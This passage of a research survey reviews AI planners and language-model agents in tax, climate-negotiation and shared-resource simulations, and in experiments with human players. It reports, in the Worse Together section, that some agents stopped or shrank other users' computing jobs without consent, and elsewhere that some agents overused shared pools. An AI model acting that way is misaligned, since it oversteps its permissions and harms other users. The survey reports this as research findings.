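The formula did worse here because it assumes that one worker's choices do not affect another's income. When the tax rose on a bracket that only the best builder reached, that worker bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers earned less from selling them. A standard regression put the elasticity at about 0.87, yet the formula scored best with a value of about 3. The researchers used that best-scoring value, so the comparison was with the formula at its strongest.

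The other benchmarks were no tax at all and a schedule modelled on US federal rates. The researchers did not compare the planner with a simple search for the best seven fixed rates, so it is unclear how much of the gain required reinforcement learning. The high earners learned to shift income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates, but the planner still outperformed the benchmarks.

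Zheng and colleagues could not give an intuitive explanation for the planner's schedules, which varied with the map and with who had access to resources. Danaher objects to this kind of opacity. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive", because the ranking depends on the chosen objective and on the model's omission of some responses. Zheng and colleagues also wrote that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

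### The test with human workers

The project's first paper, also called *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), used an earlier version of the game and reported a larger gain over the Saez formula, 16%, on the trade-off between equality and productivity. Its planner set a higher top tax rate and larger net subsidies for low earners.

The 2020 paper also tested an AI tax schedule on people. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played for real money. Without readjustment for human players, the schedule produced a trade-off between equality and productivity similar to the Saez formula's, and higher welfare when people were weighted by the inverse of their income.

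The schedule therefore still worked with people, which was not guaranteed for a policy trained entirely in simulation. But its clear lead in simulation on equality and productivity shrank to rough parity, possibly because human players responded to taxes differently from simulated ones. Koster and colleagues' virtual players are an attempt to close this gap between simulated and human behavior.

### The Lucas critique

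In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of new policies, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. For example, a finance ministry might use consultants' steady reported incomes to forecast the revenue from a new top tax rate. Once the rate takes effect, the consultants delay some invoices until the following year, and the forecast turns out too high.

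Zheng and colleagues claim that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the simulated workers adapt to whatever the planner does. This is partly right. The workers learned to shift income between years, which a forecast based on their earlier behaviour would not have predicted.

However, letting the workers adapt helps only if they have realistic goals and options. The workers in the grid world cannot emigrate, hide cash, set up a company or vote the planner out. The researchers also chose the utility formula and how much labour reduces utility, which they calibrated only roughly to make incomes resemble the US distribution in 2018. If they had made labour reduce utility more, a different tax schedule might have performed best.

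With only four workers, a single builder can move the price of stone. Such effects partly explain why the planner beat the formula, and they may be weaker among millions of taxpayers. The gains were smaller with ten workers, which fits this explanation, but the map also changed, and two population sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The simulated workers have also had more practice than any real taxpayer, who may see a new tax schedule only a few times in their life. Rawat describes evidence that agents that are still learning can resemble real people more closely. In US data, unemployed people who previously had little saved spent about 50 cents of each extra stimulus dollar, compared with 34 cents for those who had more, even when neither group had reached a borrowing limit. Kaplowitz's 2025 simulation, in which households learn from experience, produced a gap of about 20 cents. It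 also reproduced people's lasting caution after unemployment. Both patterns together are hard to explain with standard rational models.

Adding more agents does not solve these problems. According to Rawat, the 2024 simulator TaxAI has up to 10,000 households and uses US data. A 2025 planner in the same simulator raised output per person to 19 times its level under the 2022 US federal income tax schedule. No real US tax reform could plausibly do that, so the result mostly reflects how the simulator works.

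A more useful check is to try a policy in models that weren't used to train it. Rawat reports that Hinterlang and Taenzer did this in 2024, testing an AI system's interest-rate rules in 11 other models of the economy, and found that inflation and output varied less than under standard rules. This guards against policies that work only because of one model's quirks, though all the models could share the same mistake.

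### Climate negotiations in RICE-N

Climate policy has no central planner that can tax every country, so the RICE-N simulation lets researchers compare rules for reaching agreements instead. It combines an economic model of climate change with a set of regions that learn by reinforcement learning. The version used in a public competition had 27 regions. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes RICE-N in its most developed form.

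Each step covers five years. The regions negotiate, then each decides how much to save, how far to cut emissions, how much to trade and what tariffs to charge. The model calculates the resulting output, emissions and warming. A region's reward depends on its own consumption, which makes cutting emissions a social dilemma.

Zhang and colleagues compared two negotiation designs with a world that had no negotiation:

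- **Bilateral Negotiation.** Each region offers every other region a deal that names a cut for both of them. A region must then make the largest cut in any deal it has accepted.
- **Basic Club.** Regions propose and accept levels of emission cuts, and those committed to the same level form a club. Clubs charge tariffs on goods from regions that cut less.

Both designs substantially reduced warming for a small loss of production, and they spread the costs of cutting emissions more equally than when there was no negotiation. Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, had already tested the Basic Club in the competition. Over a century, warming was 2.09°C with the club and 4.43°C without negotiation. When the researchers let regions withdraw from their commitments, warming was 3.20°C, so nearly half of the benefit was lost.

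Entrants suggested other designs. *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (Dai, 2023) groups regions into blocs similar to customs unions and adds requirements for emission cuts. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes commitments that bind each country only if others commit too. The paper also calls for more realistic negotiations that include social factors and groups other than governments.

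The most damaging criticism came from Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), the team behind the Basic Club, who pointed out in *AI4GCC* that the software blocked any action that would break an agreement. This can make a design look successful even if the regions have learned nothing. Suppose a region deals with 54 proposals, each naming one of ten levels at random, and half are accepted. There is a 94% chance that at least one of those 27 names the top level, which the software then enforces. The competition's version of Bilateral Negotiation did score better after one round of training than after extensive training.

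Renting and colleagues also found that a tariff reduced the importer's consumption but left the exporter's reward unchanged, so clubs had no real way to punish outsiders. Climate change was barely a threat either, since damage took only about 8.5% of output even without any emission cuts. Extending the simulation to 300 years raised this to about 22%, but the regions still did not cut emissions further.

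These flaws make the competition results look more like the effects of compulsory emission cuts than of successful bargaining. *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI* (2023) gives some support to this reading. In its runs, negotiation reduced warming, but regions lost up to 20% of their utility and none gained, so they would have little reason to sign an agreement.

Two of the critics, Phillip Wozny and Erman Acar, later helped write the 2025 paper. According to Rawat's summary of it, consumption is net of foreign tariffs and the club is self-sustaining in the settings tested. If tariffs now reduce an exporter's reward, that removes one of the main objections to the club.

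Fairness remains difficult because costs can fall heavily on poor regions even when negotiation makes them more equal. In the 2023 tests, a region's cost of cutting emissions had a correlation of 0.94 with its economy's dependence on carbon, and regions with less advanced technology also tended to pay more. Wozny and colleagues recommended sharing technology and returning tariff revenue to developing countries, but the model could not yet simulate either.

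Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, avoided compulsory compliance by letting countries break their promises and pay a penalty. They simulated four identical countries from 2016 to 2085. Without penalties, agreements did little. Starting from a plan in which all made the same effort, a country that cut less reduced its own costs by 0.09 units but raised the group's by 0.20. The table gives the results for medium climate damage, with ranges across three training runs:

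| Penalty for breaking a promise | Total cost to the four countries | Highest average cut accepted, from 0 to 1 | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2–89.5 | – | – |
| Low | 85.1–85.9 | 0.68 | 5–15 of 69 |
| Medium | 85.3–85.6 | 0.83 | 0 |
| High | 85.7–88.5 | 0.32 | 0 |

A medium penalty stopped the cheating, while a high one made countries wary of promising much. Warming peaked at about 1.47°C under all three penalties, compared with 1.54–1.56°C without one, so the high penalty cost the countries money but did not make the climate noticeably worse. The setup assumes that someone can impose the penalty, but as Moll-Elsborg and colleagues note, the Paris Agreement relies on transparency and reputation instead of central sanctions.

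All of these systems combine a country's climate damage and consumption into one reward. JUSTICE, a 2025 model that Rawat describes, keeps global temperature and economic output separate. Its developers trained policies under 100 different weightings of the two and kept those that no other policy beat on both counts. Governments can then choose among these policies and make the value judgement themselves. However, the regions in JUSTICE share a common reward, so the model doesn't address free-riding.

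### Language models as taxpayers

Newer simulations replace the formula that controls each simulated worker with a language model. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each of 100 workers a short biography, with incomes and demographics based on US census data. One is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. The workers choose their hours, and another language model, the planner, adjusts tax brackets based on how earlier tax schedules performed.

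With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised social welfare by 93% over current US rates. A schedule based on Saez's approach, which the researchers tuned by trying variations on the planner's solution, raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler economy with three brackets. These results contradict the abstract, where Karten and colleagues write that the planner improves on Saez. The planner's solution did give the Saez method a good starting point, so the two may work best together.

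The 93% gain also depends heavily on how the researchers defined welfare. In the version with seven brackets, a language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with the tax, and the researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that being one bracket out of line halves a worker's utility. A planner could therefore almost double the score just by making dissatisfied workers satisfied. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a more modest result for another language-model planner, which increased equality without a large loss of productivity.

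Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or drifted depending on who won. The researchers see the first case as a tyranny of the majority. But language models are trained on many accounts of majorities exploiting minorities, so they may be reproducing a familiar pattern, and a simulation without human voters cannot rule this out.

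The tax responses raise the same doubt. If a biography says that an entrepreneur resents taxes, we should expect the model playing her to object to a higher rate. Matching the census makes the simulated workers' incomes realistic, but it does not show that they would change their hours as real people do. The Stockholm researchers' warning about biased and simplistic portrayals of marginalised groups is especially relevant here, because redistribution affects poorer people most.

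There is better evidence that language models can imitate people's survey answers. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. On a standard social survey, the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The result is impressive, but the model worked from long interviews, while the simulated taxpayers received only a few lines of biography.

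Answering a survey is also different from deciding how much to work after a tax change. A stronger test would be to have simulated taxpayers predict the response to a real reform, then compare their predictions with tax records. The reform would have to be more recent than the model's training data, since otherwise the model might repeat the known outcome instead of predicting it.

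## AI agents that share a limited resource

The language models in the tax simulations simulated people. AI agents can also use up shared resources themselves, for example when agents working for different people draw on one computing budget or book slots in the same calendar. Researchers have tested whether groups of agents conserve what they share and divide it fairly.

### The fishing lake

The best-known test is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running on the same language model, fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The setting resembles the common-pool game that Koster and colleagues ran with people, except that no planner hands out the fish.

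Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch. The simulation then reveals all the catches, the agents discuss them, and the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If the agents take 10 tons each from a full lake, the other 50 tons grow back to 100, and the agents can take the same amount next month. If they take 12 tons each, the lake recovers only to 80, and the sustainable catch falls to 8 tons each. The stock collapses if it drops below 5 tons, and a run succeeds if it lasts 12 months.

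Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake problem and on two others with the same mathematics, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, while most of the others never did.

A group could score high on equality even if it used up the shared resource. Claude 3 Haiku agents exhausted it in the first month of every run but scored 91 out of 100 for equality, a measure based on the Gini coefficient. Each agent took about 20 units, when careful use would have given it 120 over the year.

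Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a cooperative group could survive a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, the average agent's total catch roughly halved, and the equality score fell from 94.4 to 71.7. In one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The newcomer also ran on GPT-4o, the model that conserved best in the study, so different instructions were enough to make that model behave greedily.

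These models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the reasons they failed are more useful.

### Why the agents overfished

Piatti and colleagues think most models failed to work out what would happen if every agent took a large catch. When a model had to choose a catch alone, without discussion, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Discussion helped because the agents usually used it to agree on a limit. When the researchers removed discussion, agents running on the four most successful models overused the resource by 22% more.

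The researchers also tried an idea from moral philosophy: judging an action by asking "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated limit. With this warning, the resource lasted four months longer on average, and each agent gained an average of 29 more units.

However, the sentence gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many of the models could not reliably calculate, so the improvement may have come from the number rather than from moral reasoning. Asking the question without supplying the limit would distinguish between the two explanations.

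Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) partly repeated the study in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, and their results fit the simpler explanation. Large models sustained the lake with or without the extra sentence, while small models failed without it. The researchers ran each setup only three times and tested only the lake, the easiest of the three problems in the original study. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3 agents with weaker GPT-4o-mini agents and found that the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave more like it.

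### Better reasoning and selfish play

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that models that reason better did not cooperate more, which suggests that poor arithmetic is not the whole problem. Seven agents played a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, and each could contribute up to 20 tokens per round. They could also join a group whose members rewarded or punished one another.

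Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment the game is based on. GPT-4o agents contributed 13.7. Agents running on o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed only 5.4 on average, and 69% of the time they contributed 5 or less. Correct but selfish reasoning leads to low contributions, because each token returns only 0.23 tokens to the one of seven players who contributed it.

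When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of another reasoning model, o3-mini, from low to high, however, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. Its payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0, which is less than the 40 that agents would have had if they had all contributed nothing and punished nobody. Punishment probably lowered the payoff, because each token an agent spent on it destroyed three of the target's. The study is evidence that reasoning skill does not guarantee cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that newer reasoning models free-ride, because all of these models are now old.

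### Conserving in abundance, overdrawing in scarcity

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of a model each manage one household's electricity. After using its own daytime surplus, each household still needs 2.75 kWh a night from a shared reserve, so the four together need 11 kWh. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and, like many fish stocks, regrows fastest when it is half full.

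The researchers told each agent to keep its own household supplied and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone. They did not tell it to conserve the reserve, and the agents could not talk to one another. Only the speed of regrowth changed between the four main conditions. The table shows how far the reserve fell below its half-full level, on average over 24 rounds:

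| Fastest regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

All three models kept the reserve healthy while regrowth could cover demand, but overdrew it once demand exceeded regrowth. In the harshest condition, 29 of 30 runs left the reserve nearly empty, and the households then had to rely on the public grid.

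Demand exceeded regrowth by only 1.83 kWh, so the four households could have closed the gap if each had given up about 0.46 kWh of the 10 kWh it used each night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what ideal players would do. A planner acting for all four households would preserve the reserve, and so would four selfish households that valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, the selfish households would drain the reserve about as far as Grok-4.3 did.

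The models therefore behaved like impatient players, although poor planning or a failure to coordinate could produce the same result. In the harshest condition, more reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but made no clear difference to the other two models. The GPT and Gemini models were small, cheap versions, and stronger models might handle the shortage better.

### When one agent has more power

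In GovSim and the energy study, every agent had the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, May 2026) varies those rights. Four agents share a $120 pool that doubles each round, up to a maximum of $120. In the equal version, they choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. A "boss" can also take up to $30 but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool and can lie.

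The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds, with five runs per cell:

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o appears in both studies, so the high scores for equal agents do not show that models had improved since GovSim. Borah's game is easier because each agent also earns a share of whatever remains in the pool each round, which rewards restraint immediately.

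Greed did not make the king better off. GPT-5 groups earned 925 in total when the agents were equals, or about 231 per agent, but only 185 in total under a king. Even a king who took all 185 would have earned less than the average agent in a group of equals.

GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions, yet as king it took 96% of what the others had left, so poor arithmetic cannot explain these collapses. Knowing the limit seemed to be enough in the fishing lake, but here it did not restrain an agent that had the power to exceed it.

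### Rules that the agents write

People who share a fishery often protect it by making rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) studies AI agents that can do the same. Five agents fish a lake like the one in GovSim, but each needs 7 tons of fish a month to survive. They can propose laws, written as short computer programs, and a law takes effect if a majority votes for it. Laws can cap catches, move savings between agents or expel an agent.

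Self-government seemed to help when the lake could supply 50 tons a month, well above the 35 that the group needed. The share of runs that lasted the full 12 months without any agent starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, though this gain is not statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons.

In the harshest version, the sustainable catch shrank to 28 tons, enough for only four agents. Self-government raised the success rate only from 0% to 2.5%, or one run in 40. Agents often proposed expelling someone but almost always voted against it. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the rate to 15%, though the increase could be due to chance.

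A stock of 100 tons in a common treasury worked better, raising success to 27.5%. In ten of the 40 runs, all five agents survived because they voted to share the savings. Longer reasoning raised success to the same rate, but every group that succeeded did so by removing members, which few people would call equally fair.

Rehm used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, all smaller or older than the best available by the end of 2026.

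### One agent each, or one for everybody

More capable models also have trouble when each agent serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, which are closer to the strongest models of late 2026 than those in the fishing and energy studies.

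In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget that cannot cover all their jobs. With Opus 5, coordinators achieved 64% of the best possible value, teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30%, and teams that could not communicate achieved 7%. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Larger teams also had many agents that never did anything. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at some point, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. Some other failures came from bad timing. When agents placed a group food order or booked a trip, one user's special request was almost always sent to the agent making the purchase, but in a third to a half of runs that agent paid before the message arrived.

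The models also differed in how they treated other users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.6 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so scoring agents by the total value of completed jobs can reward unfair conduct. The comparison favours Anthropic's models, and the work came from an Anthropic fellowship programme. A Claude model also judged whether users had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

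Clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3% in a fully booked clinic where patients' agents sought urgent appointments. A coordinator without those instructions reached 84.3%. In the computing budget task, adding a leader that ranked jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

A coordinator is close to an AI planner because it decides whose jobs will not run. It did better on a score that the researchers built from the priorities implied in users' requests, but a user whose job came last might still prefer an agent of their own.

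Agents can also waste a resource without any conflict of interest. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine Claude Haiku agents chose between two sites that could together complete eight jobs. After the researchers shared evidence that the first site was working, all nine agents chose it in all 24 runs of one condition. They completed six jobs and left the second site idle. The agents had identical prompts and could not see one another's choices, so nothing led them to split up.

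### How steerable the agents are

Instructions can change the behaviour of language-model agents a lot. Rehm tested this by showing agents the same law, which would expel a named member, with different short notes attached. Under the worst scarcity, agents voted for their own expulsion 34% of the time without a note, 91% with a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a note about acting in their own interest.

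Details that nobody would regard as instructions also affected the vote. An expulsion law won 8.3% of votes when the ballot named the victim. It won 54.7% when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot named nobody, so a designer could change who gets expelled by changing the ballot's layout. In the second case, two-thirds of voters mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most had not overlooked it.

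Instructions have less influence in some longer games. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave agents either an altruistic starting belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one. The agents then fished for up to 50 rounds without knowing the formula that determined their payoffs. In a lake where the fish stock regrew quickly, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups lasted, and the mix of starting beliefs explained 2%. Some altruistic groups starved because they caught too little. A note attached to a single vote may have a stronger effect than a belief given at the start of a long game.

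When instructions do work, the operator of a shared lake can use them to make agents show restraint, but a user who wants more fish can also use them to make an agent pursue profit. If users write the instructions for their own agents, they face a social dilemma, because each gains by telling their agent not to hold back. Köbis and colleagues' results on delegated cheating suggest that some users would do this. Steering agents therefore helps fairness and conservation only if someone responsible for the whole group can set instructions that individual users cannot override.

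### Cooperative agents among human-like players

People might not cooperate even if every AI agent around them did. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) explores this with a mathematical model that involves no language models or real people. Each simulated player has a fixed probability of contributing to a public goods game. Players who earn more leave more copies of themselves in the next generation, so profitable strategies spread. AI agents replace some of the other players in each group.

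When the AI agents always contributed, total contributions rose, but players were no more willing to contribute because each coin they put in still returned less than one coin to them. When players controlled the agents, they made the agents contribute and kept their own coins. Only agents that copied the player's choice made players more cooperative.

The four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, in which a coin returns 0.4 to the player who pays it, shows why. Suppose that each of the other three places has a 50% chance of holding a copying agent. A player who pays in one coin then brings in another 1.5 on average, which return a further 0.6, so the player breaks even. In general, contributing pays when

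multiplier ≥ *n* ÷ (1 + *s* × (*n* − 1)),

where *n* is the number of players and *s* is the share of the other places that copying agents fill. Without such agents, the multiplier must be at least *n*. If they fill every other place, any multiplier above 1 is enough.

In the model, agents copy the player perfectly and within the same round. Real agents would have to predict the choice or rely on past behaviour, and real people do not respond to payoffs alone. Owners also have a reason to switch the copying off, because an owner whose agent copies a generous stranger spends a coin and gets 0.4 back. Hintze and Adami suggest that governments could set rules for how such agents behave, which would take that choice away from the owners.

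## Experiments where an AI sets the rules for groups of people

Simulated players can respond to a rule only in ways their designers allowed for. Google DeepMind researchers have therefore tested AI planners on groups of people playing for money, in two studies with about 9,700 participants from the UK and the US. One planner was designed to win the players' votes, and the other to get the highest total for the group.

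### Training a planner to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. One player receives 10 coins each round, and the other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. A planner, which the players know as a "referee", decides how to share out the fund. The researchers call their method Democratic AI, and it works as a loop:

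1. **Collect human play.** The researchers recorded about 4,000 people playing under a variety of sharing rules.
2. **Train virtual players.** Neural networks learned to predict how many coins a person would pay in next, given what everyone had paid and received so far.
3. **Train a planner.** The planner shared out the fund in simulated games, and its reward was the number of virtual players who voted for it over a rival rule.
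4. **Test it on new people.** Groups played under the AI scheme and a rival, then voted.
5. **Repeat.** The new games went into the data for the next round of training.

In *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review partly by the same researchers, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues explain why the repetition matters. A planner needs a good model of how people will respond to its scheme, but nobody can observe that response until the scheme exists. The first virtual players can therefore only imitate people who played under other rules.

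The virtual players also had to vote. In early trials, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to their starting coins, so the researchers built the votes on that. If one scheme pays a player *d* more than the other on this measure, the chance that the player votes for it is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.4 × *d*)).

One extra coin over the whole game makes *d* equal to 0.5 and the chance of a vote 67% for a player who receives 2 coins a round, but the chance is only 53% for a player who receives 10. The poorer players also had three of the four votes, so the planner had a strong incentive to favor them.

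Training took 10,000 updates, each using 512 games played under the new scheme, for a total of about 5 million games. The planner received information only about the current round and had no memory of earlier ones. The researchers imposed this limit so that they could draw the finished scheme as a simple chart.

In the test with people, each group played ten rounds with equal shares, then ten under the AI scheme and ten under a rival scheme, in random order. Players had to work out both schemes from their payouts. They then voted on which one to use for four more paid rounds. A scheme's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

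### The three rival schemes

The main rivals were the strict egalitarian, libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. If a player starts with *e* coins and pays in *c*, and the group pays in *C* altogether, the payouts are:

- **Equal shares:** 1.6 × *C* ÷ 4
- **Shares by contribution:** 1.6 × *c*
- **Shares by relative effort:** 1.6 × *C* × (*c* ÷ *e*) ÷ *P*, where *P* is the sum of *c* ÷ *e* over all four players

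Suppose that the players start with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, and the three poorer players pay in everything. If the rich player does the same, the fund receives 16 coins and *P* is 4. Relative effort then pays everyone 1.6 × 16 × 1 ÷ 4 = 6.4 coins. The table shows what the players hold at the end of the round if the rich player pays in everything or nothing:

| Scheme | Rich player pays in 10 | Rich player pays in 0 |
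|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Rich 6.4, others 6.4 each | Rich 12.4, others 2.4 each |
| By contribution | Rich 16.0, others 3.2 each | Rich 10.0, others 3.2 each |
| By relative effort | Rich 6.4, others 6.4 each | Rich 10.0, others 3.2 each |

When payouts depend on relative effort, the poorer players end with twice as much if the rich player contributes everything, but he loses 3.6 coins by doing so. When payouts are proportional to contributions, he gains 6 coins by contributing and the poorer players gain nothing from it. To win votes, a planner has to keep the rich player contributing while still paying the other three well.

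The researchers also built a family of rules that blend these three in different proportions and held simulated elections between them. Relative effort beat every other rule, so they trained the planner against it. The elections produced no majority cycles, so the problem behind Arrow's theorem did not arise.

### How people voted

The AI scheme won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against shares by contribution and 54.5% against shares by relative effort. The preprint by Koster and colleagues breaks the votes down by how much the poorer players started with. The last column is for another AI planner, trained on "rational" simulated players who tried only to maximise their own return:

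| Coins for each poorer player | AI's votes against equal shares | Against shares by contribution | Against shares by relative effort | Against the rational planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% | 51% |
| 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% | 64% |
| 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% | 48% |

The 54.5% figure appears to be slightly wrong. It comes from 951 votes out of 1,744, but the votes for the five starting splits add up to 1,768, which would make it 53.8%.

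Under the greatest inequality, most people preferred the relative effort rule to the AI scheme. The published paper pools the two most unequal splits, which puts support for the AI scheme at 47.4%, and reports no reliable difference. However, its one-sided test could only have detected a lead for the AI scheme. In the researchers' simulations, relative effort was also the best rule when the poorer players had 2 coins each.

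The virtual players predicted which scheme would win overall better than they predicted the margin. In votes between the AI scheme and relative effort, virtual players gave the AI scheme 51% to 52% of their votes at every starting split, while real people gave it 44% to 65%.

The AI scheme won 57.2% of votes against the rational planner. When players started unequally, the rational planner paid mostly the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped paying in, which left the whole group with less, including those three. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two planners were about equally popular. Data on real behaviour therefore seems to matter most when players start unequally. Planners such as the AI Economist could have the same problem, because their simulated workers also maximise their own payoff.

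Human data may not always be necessary, though. Tacchetti and colleagues trained a planner for the same kind of game on simulated players, who adapted quickly while the planner changed slowly. The planner learned to encourage contributions, and this carried over to real people.

The researchers also compared the AI scheme with human referees, recruiting 61 people who had played the game before. They trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The poorer players in this test started with 4 coins each. The AI scheme won 62.4% of votes according to the published paper and 63.3% according to the preprint. Players did not know which referee was human, and the researchers delayed the AI's decisions so that it would not win votes by being faster.

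The referees had three full training games, compared with the AI's millions. But the referees could remember how each player had behaved in earlier rounds, which the AI could not, and they had a lifetime's experience of sharing things with other people. The result is good evidence that the AI did better than briefly trained amateurs, but little evidence of how it would compare with experienced tax officials.

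### Why the AI scheme was popular

The AI scheme mostly paid people according to relative effort, which offset the unequal start. Unlike the pure relative-effort rule, it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. This gave the rich player a reason to keep contributing and meant that generous players did not have to support free riders.

The human referees were more reluctant to give the rich player a low payout. They also gave too little to poorer players who had paid in most of what they had. When all the players started with 10 coins, the AI scheme paid generous players more than a share proportional to their contributions. Tacchetti and colleagues think this helped people learn sooner that paying in was worthwhile.

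The AI scheme was popular mainly because most players expected to earn more under it, so the votes were not a pure measure of fairness. After voting, players answered questions about the two referees, including which was fairer and which would leave them better off personally. The answer about personal gain was by far the best predictor of their vote. The AI scheme did combine high total earnings with low inequality.

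### A shared pool that can run out

In the Democratic AI game, players receive new coins every round, so greed in one round does not reduce what is available in the next. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, the published version of the common-pool study, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a game where greed in one round leaves less for later rounds. The shared pool starts full, at 200 units, and whatever the four players return to it grows by 40%.

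The researchers compared the AI planner with rules that hand out the whole pool each round. If the pool holds *R* units, a player receives

*w* × *R* ÷ 4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (the player's last return ÷ everyone's last returns).

When *w* is 1, everyone receives an equal share. When *w* is 0, shares are proportional to what players returned in the previous round. The mixed rule sets *w* to 0.5.

Players must return about 71% of what they receive to keep the pool stable. If they return a fraction *f* of a pool of *R*, the next round's pool is 1.4 × *f* × *R*, which equals *R* when *f* = 1 ÷ 1.4. A group with a full pool can therefore keep 57 units a round indefinitely. If it keeps 80 units, or 40%, and keeps taking 40% each round, the pool shrinks by 16% a round and holds only 35 units after ten rounds.

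Equal shares give each player a reason to take too much. A player who keeps all 50 units of their first share takes about 36 more than is sustainable. If the others return 71%, the pool then falls to 150, and all four players bear that loss equally. Under proportional shares, a player who returns nothing receives nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to return and can never get back into the game.

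In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each rule:

| Rule | Total taken home | Gini coefficient | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | Low | About 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | Highest of the three simple rules | Just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| AI planner | About 150% more than proportional | Just over 0.2 | 65% | 55% |

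The paper doesn't make clear whether the 55% refers to all games or only to those that lasted. It probably refers to all 40 games, because 55% of 40 is a whole number, 22.

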